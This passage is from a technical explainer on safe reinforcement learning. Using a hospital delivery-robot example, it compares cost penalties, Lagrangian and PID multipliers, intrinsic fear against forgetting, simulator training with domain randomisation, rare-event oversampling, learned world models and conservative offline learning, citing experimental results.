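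One method subtracts cost from reward at a fixed one-to-one rate. In a task where a humanoid must keep to a speed limit, this lowered the final cost from 1,153 to 1. In a task where the agent pushes a block among hazards, the same penalty lowered it only from 228 to 151. The method was safe on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest.

A penalty's effect can also change abruptly with its size. *Saute RL* (2022) introduced a method that shows the agent how much of its budget remains and penalises the agent once the budget runs out. On a navigation task in *CRAX*, penalties of 1 and 5 both left the cost at about 93, nearly four times the budget, but a penalty of 20 cut it to 12. On the block-pushing task, a penalty of 5 was enough. The penalty of 20 also lowered the recorded reward on the navigation task from 34.6 to −11.2, although that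 figure probably includes the penalties.

### Letting training set the penalty

With the Lagrangian methods mentioned earlier, designers do not have to guess a penalty. Training adjusts a penalty weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, to keep the agent within its cost budget. The policy learns to maximise reward minus λ times cost, and after each batch of episodes the multiplier changes by

> λ ← max(0, λ + α(*J* − *d*))

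where *J* is the measured cost per episode, *d* is the budget and α is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint, which rises when the agent is over budget and can fall when it is safely under.

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.05 collisions per shift, and that λ starts at zero and is updated every 20 shifts with α = 100. A robot that always cuts the corner has 0.2 collisions per shift, 0.15 over budget, so each update adds 15 points to λ. It takes 34 updates, and about 136 collisions, for λ to pass the break-even value of 500. With α = 1,000, it would take four updates and 16 collisions.

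The multiplier then swings above and below 500 instead of settling there. Suppose the policy takes ten updates to respond. With α = 100, λ climbs to about 650 before the robot starts slowing down at every corner. That puts the robot 0.05 under budget, so λ falls by only 5 points per update. λ takes 30 updates to return to 500, and the robot starts cutting corners again ten updates later. The cycle repeats every 53 updates or so, with about 53 collisions in each burst. The robot averages exactly 0.05 collisions per shift over a whole cycle, but collides at four times that rate during each burst. A larger step size would not shorten the bursts in this example, because it would widen the swings in λ by the same proportion.

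In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trace such oscillations to the multiplier's update rule. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses over the budget, which control engineers call integral control. It keeps rising while cost is above budget, so it peaks when cost has fallen back to the budget, a quarter of a cycle after cost does. They also point out that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. The agent may therefore go through many policies that break the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

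Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard device in engineering. With *e* for the current excess, *J* − *d*, the multiplier becomes

> λ = max(0, *K*_p × *e* + *K*_i × (sum of past *e*) + *K*_d × (latest change in *e*))

The middle term is the old rule. The first, proportional term responds to the present excess and disappears with it. If *K*_p were 2,000, the robot's excess of 0.15 would add 300 points at once, and they would go as soon as the robot was back within budget. The last, derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is climbing, perhaps before the cost reaches the budget, but it can make training unstable. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the plain multiplier and the cost oscillated throughout training. The PID version damped these swings and greatly reduced violations.

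Later comparisons are less clear. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID and plain Lagrangian methods, even after considerable tuning. On one driving task, PID had a lower average cost during training (13.7 against 16.7), but 1% of its episodes exceeded a cost of 83, compared with 64 for the plain Lagrangian method.

The *CRAX* benchmark measures how far cost exceeded the budget, averaged over the whole of training, for four methods at the easiest level. PID exceeded the budget by less than the plain multiplier on every task where either did so. P3O, which starts with a penalty weight of 0.01 and raises it by 10% at a time, did worst of the four. Its average excess on the speed-limit task was larger than the whole budget, even though its final policy was safe. P3O also learned fastest on average, so a designer who looked only at final policies and training speed might well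 choose it.

The methods rank differently when judged by their final policies. Across all three levels, the plain multiplier ended within budget in 23 of 24 cases and PID in 19, though it generally earned low rewards. The six failures exceeded the budget of 25 by at most 1.5. A method that steers average cost towards the budget will often finish slightly above it, so designers who must not exceed a limit should train with a budget below that limit. For the plain multiplier, lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward by more than raising it to 35 increased it.

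### Anticipating the drift

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that PID is too sensitive to its three constants. (In *CRAX*'s tuning experiments, PID's cost stayed close to the budget under most settings, so the sensitivity may depend on the task.) They borrow another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control, and change two things.

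The first change is to the target. A new agent is usually far over budget, and a multiplier that tries to close the whole gap at once overshoots. Zhang and colleagues therefore lower the target gradually from the agent's initial cost *J*₀ to the budget. If the cost is steady at the start, the target at time *t* is

> *d* + (*J*₀ − *d*)(1 + *ct*)e^(−*ct*)

where *c* sets the speed. For the delivery robot, with *c* = 0.1 per update, the target would start at 0.2 collisions per shift and fall to 0.11 after 20 updates and 0.056 after 50. The method thus tolerates some early violations in order to avoid later bursts, which may be a poor bargain if each violation injures someone.

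The second change adds a running estimate of how factors other than the multiplier affect the cost, such as changes in the policy and random variation. The method adjusts the multiplier to cancel these estimated effects instead of waiting for an excess to accumulate. PID is a special case of the resulting formula.

In Car Button, a simulated car has to press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on this task with each method. Averaged over five runs, the cost exceeded the limit in 89.8% of training episodes with the plain multiplier, 85.1% with PID and 50.2% with the new method. The average cost per episode was 84, 69 and 34, respectively. Even the lowest was above the limit, which appears from the paper's figures to be 25.

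This is a large improvement, but it depends on the learning algorithm. With two others, DDPG and TD3, all three methods exceeded the limit in about 99% of episodes on the same task. PID did worse than the plain multiplier in several cases, such as with PPO on a task where a racing car pushes a box (70.8% against 57.9%). The runs also varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 to 19 percentage points on Car Button. Some of the other results need checking against the raw data, because the same DDPG figures appear in two tables for different tasks, with the labels for PID and the plain multiplier swapped.

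All these methods use one multiplier for the whole task. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state, so a robot could face a high penalty at blind corners and none in open corridors. The network can make the oscillations worse, partly because it may over-penalise safe states near hazards. To make up for the multiplier's delay, the paper adds a quadratic penalty that responds immediately.

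A multiplier, like the budget itself, limits only the average cost per episode, so an agent with a budget of 25 could incur a cost of 2,500 in one episode out of 100 and none in the rest. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of recent episode costs with a reference distribution that the designers regard as acceptable, and uses no multiplier. The next update optimizes only for reward if the two distributions are close enough, and only for lower cost otherwise.

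On a navigation task with a limit of 25, SteinGate stayed within the limit in 98.7% of episodes in the last fifth of training, compared with 25.8% for constrained policy optimization, an established method that limits average cost. Among the episodes within the limit, SteinGate earned about half as much reward as constrained policy optimization. The bursts in the robot example would be easy to miss in an average over a whole cycle, and a check on recent episodes should catch them sooner.

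### Why the lesson fades

An agent can also forget that an action is dangerous after learning to avoid it. Many agents keep their recent experience in a replay buffer and train their network on random samples from it. While the delivery robot still cuts the corner every time, a buffer of 10,000 passes holds about 100 collisions. Once it has learned to slow down and cuts the corner only through random exploration, on 5% of passes, the buffer holds about five. If the designers then reduce exploration until it cuts on 0.1% of passes, the expected number falls to 0.1, so the buffer usually contains no collisions. The network keeps training on passes where cutting the corner saved time and did no harm, and its estimate of the value of cutting can rise until the robot hits someone again.

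Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier once its training data no longer include the relevant examples. A larger penalty does not prevent this, because the record of the penalty is dropped from the buffer along with the record of the collision. Keeping all past experience only delays it, because violations become an ever smaller share of the data. An agent that stores a separate number for each action in each situation does not have this problem, because nothing overwrites the number for an action it has stopped taking.

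Limited buffers are still in use. One algorithm in *CRAX* keeps the latest million steps out of 500 million, so a violation drops out of its data after 0.2% of the training run. An adaptive penalty can add to the problem, because the multiplier falls during the same quiet period in which the violations disappear from the buffer. (A later section describes an experiment that measured forgetting in the game Pong.)

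Lipton and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a simple game. A player stands on a slope and steps left or right, with a little random slippage. Each turn gives more reward the higher the player stands, but a player who goes past the top falls off and the game ends. A deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the value of each action, soon found a good policy. With further training it began always moving right, and it kept falling off for as long as training continued.

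Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe is near:

1. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last *k* states before it into a danger buffer that it never empties. States further from any catastrophe go into a safe buffer.
2. It trains the fear network on equal numbers of states from the two buffers, to output the probability *F* that a state is dangerous.
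3. When it updates the value of an action, it subtracts λ*F* for the state the action leads to. Here λ is a fixed "fear factor", not a Lagrange multiplier, and it rises gradually from zero at the start of training.

However rare catastrophes become, half of the fear network's training data still come from the danger buffer.

The penalty could make the agent avoid states that are useful as well as dangerous, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear factor is λ, and the best policy without the penalty spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. Then the best policy with the penalty has an average reward within λε of the maximum. This is because the original policy would lose at most λε to the penalty, the new policy scores at least as well with the penalty included, and removing the penalty can only raise its score. With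 a fear factor of 0.5 and an ε of 10%, the loss is at most 0.05. With the fear factor of 40 that they used on the slope, λε reaches 1 when ε is 2.5%, so from that point the bound is too loose to rule out any loss. The bound also doesn't limit the number of catastrophes.

On the slope, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the result depended on *k*. With *k* = 5, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others kept failing because their fear networks detected danger only in the last five moves, when the state was already irrecoverable. Raising *k* to 20 gave the agents time to correct.

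Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three Atari games tested, but in *Seaquest* the agent lost lives about as often as before. In the simple tasks, sampling catastrophes more often from the ordinary buffer did not improve on the plain network, so the labelled states before each catastrophe seem to matter as well as the stored violations. These small experiments from 2018 used one type of algorithm. They show that forgetting can happen and that a permanent record can prevent it, but not how often forgetting happens in larger systems.

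The record also has to start with real violations, unless a simulator or a log can supply them. Stopping training before release is a simpler precaution, since a network that no longer changes cannot forget. If the robot has to keep learning in the hospital, its designers should permanently keep every collision, and the seconds before it, in the training data.

### Warning signs in training curves

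Designers can spot most of these problems by plotting reward, violations and the penalty weight on the same time axis.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward climbs, and violations stay at the level of an unpenalised agent | The penalty is below break-even, or the agent cannot recognise the hazard | The gain from the unsafe action divided by its violation probability |
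| Violations and reward are both near zero from early on | The penalty is so large that the agent does almost nothing | A smaller penalty, or one that rises gradually |
| Cost and multiplier move in waves, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind | The multiplier responds too late | A proportional term |
| The multiplier keeps climbing and cost stays flat | No policy can meet the budget, or the agent has not found one | The cost of a simple policy that designers know to be safe |
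| The multiplier stays at zero | The agent meets the budget without any penalty | A tighter budget |
| Violations return after a long quiet period | Forgetting, or a multiplier that has fallen too far | The number of violations left in the training data, and the multiplier just before they returned |

Low cost can be misleading without the reward. In the hardest version of a *CRAX* task in which a six-legged robot must walk with some of its feet off the ground, both the plain multiplier and PID finished with a cost of about 1.5 and a reward of zero. In two other tasks, at the easiest level, even an agent that ignored cost finished within budget, so staying within budget on those tasks doesn't show that a safety method works.

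Averages can hide rare bad episodes, so designers should also plot the worst 1%. On the driving task in *Saute RL*, the paper's own method had an average cost of 0.22 during training. At least 99% of its episodes had no cost, so the rest must have averaged at least 22.

One training run is not enough to judge any of these curves. In the *CRAX* experiments, the 95% confidence interval for the final score extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two runs per method, 40% with three, and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs gave similar results only by chance, as the next 17 runs showed.

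## Training in a simulator first

A robot that learns from penalties in the real corridor has to have its collisions there. In a simulator it can have them without hurting anyone. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Engineers build a simulator from floor plans, the laws of physics and the robot's measured properties, or they train a neural network on recordings to predict what happens next.
2. The agent trains inside the simulator with a penalty or a cost budget, and commits its violations there.
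3. The simulator draws uncertain quantities, such as the grip of the floor, at random for each episode. This is domain randomisation.
4. The engineers add a safety margin for the simulator's errors, for instance an extra cost for actions whose results it predicts poorly.
5. They copy the policy to the real robot. If they do this without any further training, the transfer is "zero-shot".

### Cheaper violations, not fewer

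An agent needs as many violations to learn from a penalty in a simulator as it does in the real world. With a 1% risk and a penalty of 1,000, the robot still needs about 16 collisions to learn to slow down, but simulated collisions use only computing time. If 4,096 simulated copies of the robot each pass the corner once every ten seconds, they have about 41 collisions in the first ten seconds. A neural network may need thousands more to learn about many different corners, and the designers can run those in the simulator too.

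Robotics laboratories work at this scale. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) used 4,096 parallel simulations to teach a humanoid robot to soften its falls and stand up again, then ran the policy on a real robot without further training. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports 200 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics card. At 50 decisions per second, a common rate for walking robots, that is about 46 days of walking. In *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the robot maker Figure describes simulating years of walking in a few hours and running the resulting network on ten real humanoids, but does not say how often they fell.

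Researchers who count failures on real robots report few of them, but they also run few trials. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a humanoid crossed stones, stairs, gaps and beams in 37 of 40 real trials, with no tuning on the real course. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) counted 21 falls in 1,024 simulated runs of 30 seconds each, and illustrates the transfer to hardware with one continuous run.

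### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in a simulator and in the real system. Suppose training brings the delivery robot's violation rate down to 0.0001 per pass in simulation. In the hospital, 1% of passes involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a bed parked across the corridor, and on those passes the rate is 5%. The real rate is then

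> 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006

which is six times the simulated one. At 20 passes per shift, the robot has a collision about every 83 shifts instead of every 500. More training in the same simulator would hardly help, because even a simulated rate of zero would leave a real rate of 0.0005. If the engineers instead added half of the missing conditions to the simulator, and the robot learned to handle them, the real rate would fall to about 0.00035.

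Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, measured a gap between simulation and reality on a humanoid robot. A policy that saves energy tends to take short steps and land on the nearest edge of a stair or gap. Stepping on an edge nearly always works in simulation because simulators simplify the physics of contact, but a real foot often slips. They trained one policy with a penalty for placing feet near edges and one without it.

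| Terrain | Simulated success, no edge penalty | Real success, no edge penalty | Simulated success, edge penalty | Real success, edge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100% | 8 of 10 | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs down | 99.82% | 6 of 10 | 99.95% | 10 of 10 |
| Deep gap | 99.94% | 3 of 10 | 100% | 8 of 10 |

Each terrain had only ten trials, but across all three the penalty cut real-world failures from 13 in 30 to 2 in 30. The designers added the penalty because they knew where their simulator was wrong. The simulation results alone would not have justified it, since success rates with and without it differed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

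Domain randomisation is meant for errors that designers cannot locate so precisely. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) randomises the friction of the ground, the mass of the robot's body and its default joint positions, and simulates shoves as sudden changes in velocity. Zhu and colleagues also degrade the simulated camera images with noise, blur and missing patches, and delay them by one frame. A policy that works across all these variations cannot depend on one exact value of friction, so it is more likely to work on the real robot, where the friction probably lies within the simulated range.

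The method handles wrong parameter values better than missing phenomena. If no version of the simulated corridor contains a parked bed, varying the friction will not teach the robot about beds. Simulations can also leave out what happens after a fall, because they typically stop when a walking robot's body touches the ground. A real robot that falls is then in a situation its policy was not trained on, and its movements become unpredictable. *ViSiR-Parkour* therefore waits 0.1 seconds before ending the episode. Longer waits made the policy too cautious for hard terrain, and shorter ones gave it too few examples.

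Some gap between simulation and reality remains even in successful transfers. In *BFM-Zero* (2025), a humanoid's average error in following six reference motions was 1.14 on the real robot and 0.78 in a matched simulator. The paper describes this difference as acceptable because it is small per joint. Whether the delivery robot can tolerate a similar loss of accuracy depends on how closely it passes people.

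### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Randomised training limits the average cost over all the simulated versions, and the real system may be worse than the average. As and colleagues prove that the real cost is at most the simulated average plus a term that grows with the mismatch between simulated and real dynamics, in the situations the policy visits. Nobody can measure that mismatch without real data. Their method, SPiDR, substitutes something measurable, which is how much the simulated versions disagree with one another. At each step, several versions of the simulator predict the next state from the same state and action, and training uses the cost

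> *c̃* = *c* + λ*v*

where *c* is the ordinary cost, *v* is the variance of the predictions, added up over all components of the state, and λ here sets the degree of caution. Eight versions were enough in their tests.

Suppose the versions of the corridor differ in how well the floor grips. When the robot brakes from walking pace, their predictions of its next position have a standard deviation of 1 cm, or a variance of 0.0001 square metres. At high speed the standard deviation is 10 cm and the variance is 0.01. With λ = 100, the extra penalty is 0.01 at walking pace and 1 at high speed, the same as for a collision. The robot learns to avoid high speed where its braking is uncertain, but can still move fast where all the versions give similar predictions.

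As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation stayed within their safety limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on both real machines. SPiDR's policies stayed within the limits on both. The four-legged robot completed all its trials without falling when trained with SPiDR, but fell in 88% of them when trained with a rival robust method that used only one version of the simulator. On the race car, SPiDR's cautious policy also earned more reward, because the faster one overshot its target.

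Simpler remedies did not work as well. In simulation, widening the range of the car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make plain randomisation safe. Training with a budget of zero brought the real car closer to the safety limit but not within it, partly because the learning algorithm could not meet that budget even in simulation. A tighter budget also imposes the same caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

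SPiDR's guarantee holds only if λ*v* is at least as large as the true effect of the mismatch, which designers cannot check from simulation alone. If every version of the simulator omits the parked bed, their predictions will agree and all be wrong. Still, disagreement between versions can sometimes flag a mismatch that no version includes. In one test, the car trained on a simplified model and then drove in a simulator with realistic tyre forces, and only SPiDR stayed within the limit. To choose λ, As and colleagues first set it so that the extra cost is about as large as the ordinary cost. They then deploy the most cautious policy on the real machine and lower λ in steps until the measured cost is close to the budget.

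Learned models need the same kind of margin. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add an uncertainty penalty to the costs that a learned model predicts. They prove that, with high probability, a large enough penalty keeps every policy safe during training. But the penalty their proof requires is severe. For a task with 100 states and two actions, at 95% confidence, it is about 11/√*n* times a further constant, where *n* is the number of times an action has been tried in a state. Bringing the 11/√*n* factor down to 0.1 takes about 12,100 tries of every action in every state.

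In practice, the method scales the penalty by a factor that adapts after each episode, much as a Lagrange multiplier does. A simulated running robot with a speed limit broke the limit in fewer than two of 100 training episodes. PPO with an adaptive penalty broke it in 108 of 1,000 and reached about the same final reward. On a racing task that allowed no skidding, the method still had violations in 93 of 200 episodes, so a learned model reduced real violations there but did not eliminate them.

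### Making rare events common

A realistic simulator produces rare events as rarely as the world does. Suppose someone steps out at the worst possible moment once in 1,000 passes, and the trained robot hits that person one time in ten. This gives the collision rate of 0.0001 in the example above, so ordinary simulation needs a million passes to produce 100 collisions. If the simulator makes someone step out then on half of all passes, 5% of passes end in a collision, and 2,000 passes produce 100.

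To recover the true rate, the designers use importance sampling. They multiply each collision by the real probability of the event divided by the simulated one, here 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The result is 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, as before. Training needs the same weights. Without them, the robot would learn that people jump out on half of its passes, and would creep around every corner.

Designers often don't know in advance which moment is the worst, but a second learning agent can search for it. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) applies this method to safety-critical systems in general. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the vehicles surrounding the one under test to make the manoeuvres most likely to cause a crash with it. Almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives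 the surrounding vehicles nothing to learn from, so Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. With the results reweighted as above, they estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

Later work has extended the approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the tests. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) adds a risk field to address the same shortage of information during training. The field gives the agent safety guidance continuously, not only when a crash occurs.

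Oversampling cannot correct a wrong frequency. If the designers assume that people step out once in 1,000 passes, but they really do so once in 200, the estimated collision rate will be five times too low however many passes are simulated. The designers have to get that frequency from records of the real corridor.

### Simulators learned from recordings

A hand-written simulator contains only what its engineers put in. The alternative is a world model, a neural network trained on recordings to predict the next camera image or sensor reading from the recent ones and the agent's action. The imagined runs in SMBPO used small world models, and newer ones are far larger.

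Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent practised only inside a world model, which is a learned simulator of the game. In 1,000 one-hour test games, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. To check the world model, a person attempted 16 tasks inside it and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. The model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves. The work on robots was limited to generating video.

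Players can fail in Minecraft as often as they like, but recordings of hospital deliveries or road traffic contain very little failure. This makes learning a simulator from recordings circular, because engineers want the simulator so that nobody has to get hurt, but a model trained on recordings in which nobody got hurt may not predict harm accurately.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) used models learned from 200 seconds of recordings of a four-legged robot walking without a fall. Policies trained inside these models fell in at most 0.2% of episodes simulated by the models, but in all 80 episodes of a physics simulation. Reinforcement learning had found movements that the models wrongly predicted to be safe.

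In Singh's study, a penalty for disagreement did not solve the problem. In two attempts with the same recordings, one policy stood still and the other always fell. With six million steps of broader data, a policy learned to end its imagined episodes at once, because the penalty outweighed anything it could earn by walking. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) had more success with such a penalty in *Offline Robotic World Model*, and transferred a walking policy to a real robot. But penalty weights of 0.5 or less produced policies that scored well in the model and failed on the real dynamics, and weights of 2 or more made policies too cautious. Singh used a hand-built physics model, no hardware and far less data than the original work, so the study shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

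The same bias appears in models of road traffic, which companies such as Waymo now develop. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gave two public models, Vista and GEM, the view from a car up to two seconds before a real crash. The models often predicted that the crash would not happen. A new model, trained on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and footage from accident videos, predicted crashes more accurately and still gave few false alarms.

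Where no videos of real accidents exist, engineers can cause failures on purpose. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful recordings of a robot arm, altered the actions partway through, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the altered versions to see which ones failed. A model rated 80% of failing actions as likely successes before it was retrained on these runs, and 30–43% afterwards. Retraining also increased the share of successful actions that it wrongly predicted would fail, from 31% to 38%.

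On real hardware, this method requires the robot to fail, which is harmless if it drops a cup but not if it hits a nurse. A physics simulator can produce these failures instead. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) trained world models on simulated failures and improved their predictions of real failure videos. *WorldGuide* (2026) adds failures from half-trained policies, which tend to be closer to the boundary between success and failure than random mistakes are.

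The circularity is only partial. The world model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) produced realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target, after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone. The paper shows examples but doesn't report a failure rate, and the model may have seen failures before the fine-tuning. Designers can also define violations by hand, as in SMBPO, so that the model only has to predict positions. It can partly learn this from safe recordings, but it would still have to predict positions at speeds and distances that the recordings seldom contain.

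### Checking the simulator against near misses

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries apply, has guidelines for assessing the credibility of virtual tests of automated vehicles. It asks assessors to consider five properties of a simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. Accuracy has to be measured in dangerous situations, because a simulator that is accurate enough for planning routes can still be useless for judging collisions.

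For the delivery robot, this means near misses, which are more common than collisions. The engineers should keep some recorded near misses out of the data used to build the simulator. For each one, they start the simulator a few seconds before the closest approach, replay the robot's actions, and compare the simulated closest distance with the recorded one. If the simulator is typically wrong by 20 cm, they cannot use it to tell a near miss of 10 cm from a collision.

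They should also compare frequencies. If the simulator predicts 30 near misses in a month and the robot has 50, the excess of 20 is more than three times the typical chance variation of about 5.5 (√30). Sorting the 50 by cause may reveal what the simulator leaves out. If conditions missing from the simulator occur on 1% of passes, 300 supervised passes have a 95% chance of including at least one such pass.

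Tests of a learned simulator's predictions have to cover the full length of the imagined runs used in training. When Singh removed 30% of the connections in some learned simulators, they kept 90% of their predictive skill one step ahead but only 39% at two seconds, the length of those runs. A simulator can also predict more accurately and still misrepresent how a policy behaves. One predicted the physics better than the original model at one, eight and 100 steps, yet a policy that walks well in the physics simulation fell in 39% of episodes inside it and in none inside the original model. Checking whether a policy with known real behaviour behaves the same way in the simulator is therefore also useful.

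Engineers can also stage the dangerous situation with a dummy in place of the person at risk. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested its model on recordings from a van that a safety driver drove slowly towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. A hospital could roll a dummy out from behind the blind corner and compare the robot's stopping distance with the simulator's prediction.

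### When the hazard is a person

The most serious objection to training in simulation around people is that the simulation may not reproduce how they react to the robot. Nurses step aside, hesitate, or speed up to get past, while a dummy on a cart does not react. In a replayed recording, the nurse follows the recorded path even when the simulated robot stands in the way, so the recording cannot show what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Engineers can measure a floor's friction, but a person's reaction depends on what the robot does and what the person expects it to do.

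A simulator does not have to predict exactly how each person will react to a robot if the robot's policy is safe over a wide range of reactions. Designers can randomise reactions as they randomise friction, and include people who never notice the robot. They can also favour behaviour whose safety depends little on how people react, such as moving slowly. Suppose the robot starts braking 0.2 seconds after it detects someone and slows by 2 metres per second every second. From 1 metre per second it stops within 45 cm, and from 2 metres per second it needs 1.4 metres. At the lower speed, the simulator mainly has to model the braking and the sight lines accurately, and engineers can measure both.

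This reply has a drawback, because a robot that assumes nobody will ever make way may stand still in a crowded corridor. It is also incomplete, because people change their behaviour once the robot arrives. Staff who learn that the robot always stops may begin to step out in front of it, and recordings made before its arrival won't include that habit. The engineers would have to keep recording near misses after release and retrain the robot in an updated simulator when the pattern changes.

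## Training on logged data

Suppose hospital staff drove the delivery robot by remote control for several years, and the hospital recorded every delivery. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded decisions like these. The robot doesn't act during training, so it can't hit anyone while it learns. The risk comes after release, when the policy may choose actions that the staff rarely took.

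### What the log has to contain

Researchers compare offline safety methods on DSRL, a public collection of logs from simulated tasks. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists seven fields in each log: the observation, the next observation, the action, the reward, the cost, a flag for a true ending, such as a crash, and a flag for an episode ended by a time limit.

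Confusing the flags changes what the robot learns. If a recording stops after 1,000 steps in the middle of a delivery and the learner treats this as a true ending, it assigns no value to the rest of the delivery. If a collision carries the time-limit flag by mistake, the learner counts the value of later deliveries that the robot could not have made.

Records of the probability with which the earlier policy chose each action, and of what the drivers could see or hear when they chose, also help designers check a new policy against old data.

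### Why value learning overrates actions nobody took

A standard value learner sets the value of an action to the reward it brought plus the discounted value of whichever action has the highest estimated value in the next state. If nobody took that next action in the logged data, its value is only the network's guess, and choosing the highest estimate tends to select a guess that is too high.

Suppose the robot can take the next corner at ten equally good speeds, and its estimates of their value have independent errors of about 1 point. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Each update passes this error back to the previous step, where taking the highest estimate adds another. With a discount factor of 0.99, the errors can build up to about 150 points.

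An agent that can act corrects such an error by trying the overrated action and seeing what happens. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an offline learner cannot do this, while its policy keeps moving towards the overrated actions. This is one form of distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets. A second form occurs after release, when the policy's actions lead it into states that are not in the log.

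### Careful drivers record few collisions

Suppose the log holds 100,000 passes round the blind corner. The drivers were careful and took only 0.1% of them, or 100, at speed. If 1% of fast passes end in a collision, the log contains about one collision.

One collision is too few to learn from. With 5 points for the time saved and a penalty of 1,000, the log's average for a fast pass is −5 if it contains one collision, but +5 if it contains none. The chance of none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A log with none would lead an ordinary learner to cut the corner every time, which would cause a collision about every five shifts. By the earlier arithmetic, the robot needs about 16 collisions to weigh the danger against the time saved. Drivers this careful would take 1.6 million passes to have that many.

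Designers can respond by keeping the new policy close to what the drivers did. Alternatively, they can specify which states are unsafe and use the whole log to estimate how likely each action is to lead to one.

### Staying close to recorded behaviour

Behaviour cloning, the simplest version, trains a network to reproduce the recorded actions. A perfect clone would cut the corner on 0.1% of passes, as the drivers did, and have one collision in 100,000 passes. But it would also copy the drivers' inefficiencies, and a small steering error could take the vehicle somewhere the drivers never went.

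Conservative Q-learning lets the policy improve on the drivers, but lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of action *a* in state *s*, and training chooses *Q* to minimise

> α × (E_μ[*Q*(*s*, *a*)] − E_log[*Q*(*s*, *a*)]) + ½ E_log[(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *y*)²]

- The last term is ordinary value learning. It pulls each estimate towards *y*, the recorded reward plus the discounted value of what the policy would do next.
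- E_μ is an average over recorded states, with actions drawn from μ. Designers usually set μ to the current policy or to a rule that favours the highest-valued actions. Minimising this term lowers the values of those actions.
- E_log is an average over recorded states and recorded actions. Its minus sign means that training raises the values of actions the drivers took.
- α sets the strength of the pessimism.

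For a single decision, setting the derivative to zero gives

> *Q*(*a*) = *y*(*a*) − α × (μ(*a*)/β(*a*) − 1)

where β(*a*) is the action's share of the log. Take a log with no collisions, so that *y* is 5 for cutting and 0 for slowing down. If the current policy always cuts, μ/β is 1/0.001 = 1,000, and with α = 0.01 the value of cutting drops from 5 to about −5. The policy then cuts less often, which shrinks the penalty. If training settles, it settles where both actions look equally good, with the robot cutting on about

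> 0.1% × (1 + 5/α)

of passes. That is half of all passes for α = 0.01, 0.6% for α = 1, and close to the drivers' own 0.1% for very large α. The choice of α therefore decides how far the robot may depart from the drivers.

This pessimism lowers the estimated value of rare actions, whether or not they are harmful. If the drivers had hardly ever used a safe shortcut through an empty ward, its estimated value would fall by just as much. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a large enough α keeps the policy's estimated value, averaged over its actions, from exceeding its true value. A larger log requires a smaller α. On many tasks their method achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods, and on several datasets recorded from people it was the only one to outperform simple cloning.

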